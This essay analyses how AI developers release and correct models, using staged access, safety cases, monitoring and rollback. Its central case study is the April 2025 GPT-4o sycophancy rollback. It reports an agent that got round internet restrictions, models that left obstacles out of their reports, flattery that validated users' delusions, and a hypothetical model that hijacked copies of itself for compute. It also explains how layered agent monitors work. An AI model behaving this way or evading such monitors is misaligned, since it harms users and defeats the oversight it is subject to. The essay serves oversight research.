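OpenAI did not promise a new safety case before every release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment. They would not apply to an edit to a system prompt or a safety classifier.

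OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Bloomberg reports that the company cut off the models' internet access before resuming training.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion", much like the claims and evidence that safety engineers ask for. thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

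Two days later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. It acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases. Accepting delay in return for more confidence beforehand is a notable concession from the company best known for learning through deployment. But it does not show that the safety cases are sound, and outsiders would need to see the arguments and evidence behind them to judge that.

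Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed that all AI companies be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set threshold of ability, InfoCom reported on 1 December. They leave open who would enforce this. A developer could release many updates between thresholds without demonstrating its safeguards again.

OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Updates often change how a model reasons and behaves more than how well it predicts text. Unless the other tests caught the change, an update could therefore make a model considerably more capable without triggering the rule.

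## The case for combining staged access with correction after release

A dangerous update could pass every check before release, so developers need another way to limit the damage. Some researchers therefore treat the ability to reverse a release as one layer of a safety argument. They think a developer should assess a model first, limit its early users where the risks are high, watch how people use it and be ready to restrict it, without treating any of these steps as a substitute for the others.

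Engineers call this defence in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) takes the principle from fields such as nuclear power and illustrates it with a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One of them, which had four safety mechanisms, began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one mechanism, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and the fourth prevented the bomb from detonating.

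Extra layers help less when the same cause can make several of them fail. Suppose tests before release miss 20% of dangerous faults and monitoring after release misses 30%. If the two fail independently, only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of faults get past both. But if nobody at the company has thought of a particular harm, neither the tests nor the monitors will be designed to detect it, and the second layer adds little protection against it.

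### Corrections short of a rollback

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), by some of the same researchers, gave the first full account of the last layer. It covers hosted models, which can turn out to be dangerous after release because the developer's assessment missed something or because the model became more capable later, for example when people connected it to new tools. O'Brien and colleagues also count small updates as a risk if the developer does not assess them before release, so they do not offer correction as a reason to skip that assessment.

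Rollback is only one of the corrections they describe. A developer can block particular users or allow only those on an approved list. It can limit how often people use the model, for instance by capping prompts per hour. It can remove or weaken features, by filtering outputs or stopping the model from setting its own sub-goals. It can forbid uses in which a failure would be dangerous, or cut off tools such as web browsing. It can shut the model down, which ranges from taking it off the market to destroying it.

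Developers can combine these measures. If somebody used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer might keep that model running only for customers whose safety depended on it, and move everyone else to the previous model until the developer had fixed the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues adapt a four-step process from cybersecurity:

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, decides what will trigger a correction and gives named people the authority to act. It also agrees on backup systems with customers who could come to harm if the model disappeared.
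2. **Monitoring.** Staff keep testing the live model, check its inputs and outputs, and collect reports from users, outside researchers and the press. They separate real incidents from false alarms and pass on the serious ones.
3. **Execution.** The developer alerts the authorities, contains the damage and then repairs the cause. Closing a user's account may contain the damage, but not if that user has already circulated a pathogen design.
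4. **Recovery.** The developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, before restoring access. It also investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

In one imagined incident, a model starts giving irrelevant answers to 15% of requests at 1 a.m. An automatic limit, triggered when more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory, cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that the company was hacked, and the team's leader orders a full shutdown while the chief executive is asleep. The team later finds that the model itself was responsible, having hijacked other copies of itself to get more computing power. The company does not roll back to an earlier model because it cannot yet tell whether its earlier models would do the same.

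The automatic limit in this story is less sensitive than it looks because only about a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory. If the limit applies to all requests, it takes effect only once the model is failing on about 30% of them.

O'Brien and colleagues call prevention "the best cure" and share the worry that competition will lead developers to place "undue reliance" on correction. Competition also discourages correction, because customers who have built products on a model may move to a rival if the developer withdraws it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days, but few products depended on either.

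### What developers have adopted

The leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Ee and colleagues found that these commitments left considerable gaps in monitoring and incident response after release. By 2026 developers were using many of the proposed corrections.

Anthropic used several of these measures when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the older Claude Opus 4.8, in effect rolling back one request at a time. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days so that it can find attacks spread over many requests, and it allows only approved organisations to use the version without the hacking safeguards. It also suspended access to both versions after a US government directive and later restored it. OpenAI's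 monitor for long-running agents similarly allows correction after release, because it can pause a session.

These measures match the 2023 recommendations, although the companies may have arrived at them independently. Both companies also meet the paper's basic condition by keeping control over access to their most capable models. They have made less progress on sharing authority. O'Brien and colleagues point to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line could pull to stop it. OpenAI's guidelines give a veto only to several senior leaders, and the guidelines cover training runs, not releases. Outsiders will find it harder to confirm whether customers maintain the backup systems that the paper recommends.

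### Safety cases that respond to operating data

Something has to trigger a correction, and engineers can't tell from a general complaint rate what has gone wrong. In a dynamic safety case, they tie each measurement to the claim it could refute, so they know which part of the argument to reopen when a result is bad. Denney and Pai (2024) work through an aviation example in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*.

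An aircraft steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a controller keeps it near the centre line. The safety case lists several barriers against running off the side, including emergency braking and a mechanism that disengages the neural network when it is failing. In 32 flight tests the mechanism works 24 times, so the engineers estimate its reliability at 24/32 = 0.75. They decide that in service it should fail no more than twice in ten taxi runs under the same conditions.

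Suppose that the operators want aircraft to clear the runway faster, so they let the neural network stay engaged for longer. By the original standard, the mechanism now fails four times in ten runs. No aircraft has left the runway, but the failures exceed the limit and the engineers have a reason to look again. Adding the six successes and four failures to the test results gives a new estimate:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 0.71.

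The engineers also learn that the runway markings are obscured more often than they had assumed. Together, the two changes raise the estimated chance of an overrun from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, or about 1.5 times the approved level. If the operators then tolerate larger deviations from the centre line and brake later, the estimate rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and breaks the safety target. An overrun would still occur only about once in 4,200 runs, so several hundred runs without an accident would be unsurprising. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, in which small and apparently sensible relaxations use up the safety margin while nothing visibly goes wrong.

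This method compares performance with a fixed, approved level, so it can catch the slow decline that a canary comparison misses. If every release raised the error rate by 5%, a limit set 50% above the approved level would stop the ninth release.

An AI developer could apply the method to a claim such as "our classifiers block 99% of requests for help with hacking". After each update, the developer would use data from the first users to help recheck that claim, and so maintain one argument across many releases.

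However, combining old and new test results can hide a new fault. Denney and Pai's calculation combines 32 tests of the original mechanism with ten runs of the relaxed one, but the relaxed mechanism's reliability would be only 0.6 based on those ten runs alone. A developer that combined results from before and after a model update could make the same error, especially if it had far more old data than new. The aviation figures are also illustrative, and the prototype software carries forward single estimates without their uncertainty. The larger difficulty for AI is that engineers can list the main ways an aircraft leaves a runway much more completely than the ways a chatbot might hurt someone.

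### When staging is worth the delay

Releasing an AI system to a few users first limits the damage from dangers nobody has listed, but it delays everyone else's access. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, argues that whether a staged release is worthwhile depends on how well the developer does everything else.

The term "staged release" has broadened since OpenAI used it for GPT-2 and can now cover limits on features as well as on users. For example, a developer might at first withhold fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further, or the software that helps a model carry out long tasks with tools.

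Stein-Perlman thinks staging is superfluous if a developer reliably brings out a model's dangerous abilities in testing, leaves a margin in case the tests miss something, has safeguards that resist jailbreaks, and monitors for misuse. But he doubted that any company did all of this very well, and he thinks staging matters more for companies that are bad at assessing risks and preventing misuse. He sees little need for it when a model is only slightly more capable than those already available, though he expected it to matter more once a small gain in ability could make catastrophic misuse possible. His view is tentative and concerns misuse by outsiders, so it does not settle how to release an update that might be sycophantic.

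Both of his conditions seem to have held in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse "remain immature" and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Models had also become good enough at hacking that a mistake could do serious harm.

One problem with this argument is that a developer that is bad at assessing risk may not realise that it needs to stage its releases. If its monitoring is also poor, it will learn little from the first users. Staging still keeps the model away from most potential attackers, but the developer has no good way to decide when to release it to everyone.

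### Glasswing and Astra

The best-known case of staged access began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to a group of technology and finance companies and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it wanted these organisations to fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

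By 2 June the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it gave existing partners Mythos 5 and publicly released Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards.

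Anthropic had some evidence for the change. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. The AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief test. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that going from a handful of organisations to a public version took less than three months.

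OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. It planned to release the model broadly, but Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to extend these to more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### Learning about the model and giving defenders time

A developer that wants to learn how a model behaves needs early users who resemble the later ones, and can end the early-access stage when it has learned enough. To give defenders a head start, it needs early users who maintain important software, and the stage should last until they have repaired the flaws they find or attackers have equally good tools.

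Glasswing mainly served defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes its purpose as giving them "a window of time". At launch, Anthropic planned to refine its new safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk, so it expected to learn about the safeguards from a different model and different users than Glasswing's.

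The window may be too short for defenders to repair the flaws they find. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and said the main bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. Three security organisations say in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Finding a flaw early does not help defenders who have not repaired it by the time attackers find it.

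Restricted access has also continued beyond the first models. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a verification programme with three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this later model is still open only to vetted organisations, so restricted access, supposedly the first stage, has become a lasting arrangement for the version with fewer safeguards.

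### Objections to selecting the first users

Supporters of learning through wide release can object that selected users do not represent the public. Security engineers scanning their employer's code make different requests than a student seeking advice, and they have little reason to attack the safeguards. A trouble-free year with Glasswing partners would therefore reveal little about how the public would use Fable. This is a good objection to staged access as a way of learning about a model, but not as a way of giving defenders more time.

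Selection also leaves many defenders out. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. Everyone else gets tools with the public safeguards, which OpenAI warns may block legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so it also has a commercial interest in its choice of partners.

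People who want assurance before any release have the opposite worry, that early access itself spreads dangerous abilities. Every partner brings more employees and accounts that an attacker could exploit. Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

with 50 partners, and about 0.87 with 200. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that withdraws a model even from its approved customers, because attackers could take over their accounts.

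Anthropic gives more defenders the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to use a product called Claude Security to scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. This makes misuse harder while letting many more organisations benefit, although an attacker who stole the list could still try to exploit any flaws the customer had not yet repaired.

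## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The company tested the update, tried it on a small number of users, released it in stages and monitored the results, then withdrew it within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI later explained how it had decided to release the update, and journalists interviewed some of the employees involved, so outsiders can see what each step contributed.

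OpenAI writes that the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that it praised users who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

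### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Altman announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but OpenAI gave few details in the release notes because it expected the change to be subtle. Complaints started right away. OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended.

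Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday Altman said that free users had the old version back and that the company was still restoring it for paying users (MacRumors, *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update*, 2025).

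OpenAI published two explanations that week. In the short one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The full account followed on 2 May. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the first explanation thin but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

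### How training produced the fault

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so training on the ratings can teach a model to agree with users.

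OpenAI's primary reward signal had kept sycophancy in check. Each change in the update looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but the company believes that together the changes weakened that signal's influence. OpenAI has not published the reward signals' weights, so the following numbers are invented to show how this can happen.

Suppose that the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 1.0. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer scores

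0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86,

and the flattering answer scores 0.73. Now suppose that each of three changes moves ten percentage points of weight from the primary signal to user approval. With any one of them, the candid answer still wins, by 0.82 to 0.76. With all three, the primary signal has 60% of the weight and the flattering answer wins by 0.82 to 0.74. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would see three harmless adjustments, and training on the combination would then push the model towards flattery.

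OpenAI called this an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that the company had weighted exchanges users liked too heavily in training.

User ratings probably do not fully explain sycophancy in chatbots. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several families of models. It generally rose most during fine-tuning on example answers, the stage before reinforcement learning, with especially large increases in validating people and avoiding direct answers. The study does not explain what changed in GPT-4o that April, since OpenAI also fine-tuned the earlier versions on examples, but it suggests that removing the new reward signal would leave some sycophancy.

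### What each check showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions specifically measured sycophancy. This gap was surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made their work part of the release process.

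The safety evaluations mainly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, although they also covered answers to questions about topics such as suicide and health. Tests built around malicious users will probably miss the harm a sycophantic model can do to somebody who is only asking for advice. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, so the faulty version must have scored well. OpenAI also tested for deception and factual errors, but used the results mostly to track progress, not to stop a release.

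OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. When use changes in this way, the same degree of flattery can become more dangerous and a set of tests can go out of date, even if the model stays the same.

Experienced staff also talked to the new model before its release, in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them said it felt slightly off. The published accounts disagree about how clear this warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. One member said the team found the new version too eager to keep conversations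 going and to validate users in over-the-top language. If the employees are right, OpenAI had already found the fault when it released the update.

The remaining check was the A/B test, in which OpenAI tried several candidates. The faulty version, known internally as HH, stood out as the best. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The trial missed the fault, and the fault helped the model win. OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval and then used user approval to choose between the resulting versions. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well at both steps, so the trial could not correct the error introduced in training. A larger trial would not have helped. If users prefer flattering answers 55% of the time, a hundred thousand comparisons will establish that preference more firmly than a hundred,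 but they still won't show whether the flattery is good for users.

Google's canary metrics rely on users noticing when something goes wrong. Someone who receives unearned praise may not notice a problem, and may give the answer a thumbs-up.

### Overruling the testers

Some of OpenAI's testers had a bad feeling about the update, but its test results were good. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the A/B test over the people who had talked to the model.

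Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before the release, and notes that all the scores looked strong even though the testers sensed something wrong. The number of good scores favored release, but most of the signals measured ability or popularity, and a hundred tests that all miss the same fault are no better than one at detecting it. OpenAI used testers because they were the only people in the process who could notice a kind of fault that nobody had written a test for.

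OpenAI has not published how often the same testers had raised doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they complained about every release, OpenAI had some reason to discount them. Even so, ignoring a correct warning risked much more harm than investigating a false one. Spending a few more days finding out what the testers disliked would only have slightly delayed an update that OpenAI expected few people to notice.

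### How many people used the faulty version

OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. From this we can make a rough estimate of how many met the faulty version, if we assume that everybody used GPT-4o and that people were equally likely to use ChatGPT on any day of the week. We can also count only Saturday and Sunday, when the release was complete and staff had not yet changed the system prompt (apart from the last hours of Sunday). If each person used ChatGPT on one day a week, the faulty version reached

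500 million × 2/7 ≈ 143 million people.

If each person used ChatGPT on two days a week, the chance of missing the whole weekend was 5/7 × 4/6 ≈ 0.48, so the faulty version reached about 262 million people.

The true number could be lower if fewer people use ChatGPT at weekends or if many had chosen another model. It could be higher because the estimate leaves out people who used the update only on Thursday, Friday or Monday, and because many people use ChatGPT more than twice a week. Even so, the update probably reached well over 100 million people. If OpenAI had limited it to 5% of users over the same weekend, it would have reached between 7 and 13 million.

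Most of these people would not have been harmed. Someone who wants a recipe or a spreadsheet formula loses little if it comes with a compliment. Willison told Fortune (2025) he worried that people might make important life decisions based on advice that was really meant to make them feel good. Nobody knows how often this happened. If it happened to only one in 10,000 users of the faulty version, that would be between 14,000 and 26,000 people.

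### The version OpenAI restored

A rollback makes a model no better than the version it restores. OpenAI said that the earlier GPT-4o had "more balanced behavior", and CNN (2025) got a fairly sensible answer from it when a reporter asked whether ChatGPT thought she was a god. ChatGPT offered to explore the idea metaphorically but said there was no evidence that any human is literally divine. However, one answer is very little evidence, and other evidence suggests that the restored version was also sycophantic.

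According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that it called GG internally. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and the company did not want to lose those gains. In March, Altman and other leaders had received many strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

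A week after the rollback, Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI should certainly have had tests for sycophancy, but he wondered what they would have shown. A test that only compared the April update with the version before it might have caught the increase in sycophancy, but a clean result would have meant only that the update was no worse than a version that was already too flattering.

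An independent test later that year also found problems with GPT-4o. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a benchmark by the AI researcher Sam Paech, in which the model under test has 30 conversations of 20 turns each with another model playing a trusting, easily influenced person. A third model, GPT-5, scores each turn, adding points for contradicting harmful claims or suggesting professional help and deducting them for flattery or encouraging delusions. GPT-4o told the simulated user, "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake."

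GPT-5 scored highest, with 87 out of 100, but it was also the judge and might have given higher scores to answers like its own. GPT-4o scored higher than Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. It is unclear whether Paech tested the same version of GPT-4o, with the same system prompt, that ChatGPT users had after the rollback.

OpenAI's own measurements come closer to real use. The system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, compares the two models on real conversations in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users, so the most recent GPT-4o was sycophantic three to four times as often. That version may not have been exactly the one from March. OpenAI was also measuring its own product, although it had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a model it had been serving to hundreds of millions of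 people.

The rollback therefore removed the worst of the sycophancy but left a milder form in place for months. Some of the conversations that later led to lawsuits against OpenAI took place before the April update or after the company withdrew it.

### Did the process work?

Supporters of detect-and-revert can claim this case as a success. OpenAI recognised the fault within two days of completing the release, reduced it that night and had reversed most of the update by Tuesday. Its existing tests had not found the fault, so a safety case built on them would probably have missed it too. OpenAI itself accepts that its evaluations will not catch everything and says real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

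However, OpenAI could have found the sycophancy before release. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, a competitor had a test for it, and OpenAI's own testers had noticed something wrong. A safety case would also have required someone to state that the update followed the Model Spec and to explain why the testers' doubts did not undermine that claim. That person might have dismissed the doubts, but would at least have had to look for evidence about sycophancy, and would have found none.

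Staging also helped much less than rollback. The faulty version passed its A/B test, and OpenAI then expanded the rollout from the first users to all users in about a day. OpenAI took another two days to recognise the fault, and by then it could only shorten users' exposure. A slower rollout might have helped, but only if OpenAI had paid attention to different evidence, because the users in its trial had liked the model. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a level of bad behaviour that would have stopped the rollout automatically.

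The March version is a better test of the process than the April one. OpenAI released it through much the same process, and it had a weaker form of the same fault, but there was no public outcry large enough to force a reversal. OpenAI even chose it as the safe version to go back to. If the April version had been only slightly more flattering than the March one, it might well have stayed in use too. Monitoring and rollback worked in April because the fault was so obvious that people posted screenshots to mock it. That is weak evidence that they would catch faults that users enjoy or do not notice.

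### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat bad behaviour, including deception, unreliability and problems of personality, as a reason to stop a release. This applied even if the evidence was only imperfect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. OpenAI did stop a release for bad behaviour in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but its internal tests had shown that model's faults. Stopping a release is harder when the numbers are good and only the testers object, as in April 2025, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has since held back an update in that situation. The promise also gives testers no veto, so managers can still overrule them.

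OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and did so within a few months. The GPT-5 system card includes results on fixed conversations, where the new main model did nearly three times better than GPT-4o, and results from real use. The real-use results are especially useful because they came from A/B tests, the same kind of trial that the faulty update had passed. These trials could detect sycophancy once OpenAI measured it in them instead of only asking which answers people preferred.

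For its October 2025 update, OpenAI added more tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and worked with more than 170 mental health experts. It reports that the share of responses falling short of its standards dropped by 65% to 80%. These are the company's own figures, but they cover the sort of harm that its safety evaluations had neglected in April.

OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It published its documentation for the October 2025 update weeks after releasing the update, but a year later it disclosed that the new version of GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors than the previous one.

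Other promises are harder to check. OpenAI said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, which happens inside the company. It also planned to let volunteers try updates in an "alpha" phase before release, but only "in some cases", so it could skip the phase for any particular update without breaking the promise. The phase could also miss sycophancy, since people who volunteer to try a new chatbot may like being flattered as much as anyone else. OpenAI promised users more control, and by November 2025 users could choose between personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This helps people who dislike flattery, but people who enjoy it can choose the friendlier version.

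OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up ratings or preferring versions that bring people back more often. The pressure to please users soon returned. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many people complained that it was cold, and OpenAI made it friendlier. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

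## What live monitoring detects and what it misses

Monitoring and rollback work only if someone notices the harm while a reversal can still help. Many harms a model can cause are much harder to notice than the flattery that GPT-4o's users mocked.

How soon a developer learns of a harm depends mainly on who can see it and whether they have a reason to report it. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

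| Harm | Example | What could reveal it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud and immediate | Failed requests, answers in the wrong language | Error rates, complaints | Minutes to about a week |
| Slow | Growing dependence on a chatbot | Patterns across one person's conversations, long-term studies | Months |
| Welcome to the user | Flattery, agreeable bad advice | A test for that behaviour, run on real conversations | Until somebody decides to measure it |
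| Hidden by the user | A hacking project split into innocent-looking requests | Links between requests and accounts, reports from victims | Weeks, or never |
| Outside the developer's logs | Faulty code that a customer has put into a product | Reports from customers, victims and researchers | Weeks to years |

Slow harm is hard to detect because each conversation may look tolerable on its own. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had given the teenager harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats over months. Anyone who had added up those mentions would have seen that something was badly wrong. But developers evaluate many of their controls on short interactions. To add up mentions over months, they must also keep the chats and link them to one person, which users may reasonably not want.

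If users like a harmful behaviour, as they did in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, their feedback will not reveal it, so the developer has to measure the behaviour directly.

People who misuse a model on purpose try not to be noticed. Someone planning to break into a company's network can ask about each step in a separate conversation, use several accounts, and claim the questions are for schoolwork. Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days partly to connect requests like these, but that won't help if the attacker spreads the requests over three months or across several companies' models.

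The developer's records also cover only its own service. If a customer copies the model's insecure code into a product and attackers exploit it a year later, the attack won't appear in the developer's logs. Ziosi and colleagues note that even experts find it hard to spot vulnerabilities in a complex codebase, so a closer review of the original conversation might not have caught the flaw either.

### How developers monitor a model

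The easiest signal to collect is user feedback, such as ratings and bug reports. It can reveal problems the company had not anticipated, but only if users recognise them as problems. Problems are harder to recognise when an agent misreports its work. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

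Classifiers can check conversations that nobody complains about. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* summarises OpenAI's description of its own system, published on 29 October 2026. The first layer consists of activation probes, low-compute classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms. Another AI model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If that model also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to check the evidence.

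For sensitive work, an automated step then compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). In August, when the monitoring system was less extensive, OpenAI estimated that it added 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered, Help Net Security reports.

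Reviewing a sample of activity is a way to check the classifiers. OpenAI sends for review a random 5% of the activity that its probes did not flag, because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

The AI reviewer depends partly on what a model writes while it reasons. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo “piensa” la IA* (2026), OpenAI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was substantially less reliable to monitor than that of earlier models. Monitors can still examine the model's actions, and thezvi thinks that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

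Reports from outsiders are often the only way a developer can learn about harm that its logs don't record. They tend to come late, because a victim has to notice the harm, trace it to a model and find someone at the company who will listen.

### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Suppose that a million conversations include ten harmful ones. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises

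0.9 × 10 = 9 true alerts

and

0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alerts.

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, checking about 1,000 of them takes 84 hours. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users had one conversation a week, the monitor would produce about 1.2 million false alerts a week.

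Adding another check makes the work manageable, which is why OpenAI uses several layers. If the added check passes on 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about eight true alerts and ten false ones reach a person. But the system then misses about two of the ten harmful conversations instead of one.

False alerts also make it hard to tell whether an update has made a model worse. Suppose a new version doubles the number of harmful conversations, from ten to twenty in a million. The first monitor's alerts rise from about 1,009 to 1,018. Chance alone often moves a count of that size by about 30, so nobody watching the total would notice the doubling. With the extra check, the count rises from about 18 to 26, which is more noticeable but could still be chance. A developer can therefore often act on a single alert, for instance by blocking an account, long before having good grounds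 to reverse a release.

Random sampling helps little with events this rare. The first monitor misses one harmful conversation in every million it monitors, so a 5% sample of the unflagged conversations would include about one missed case for every 20 million monitored.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

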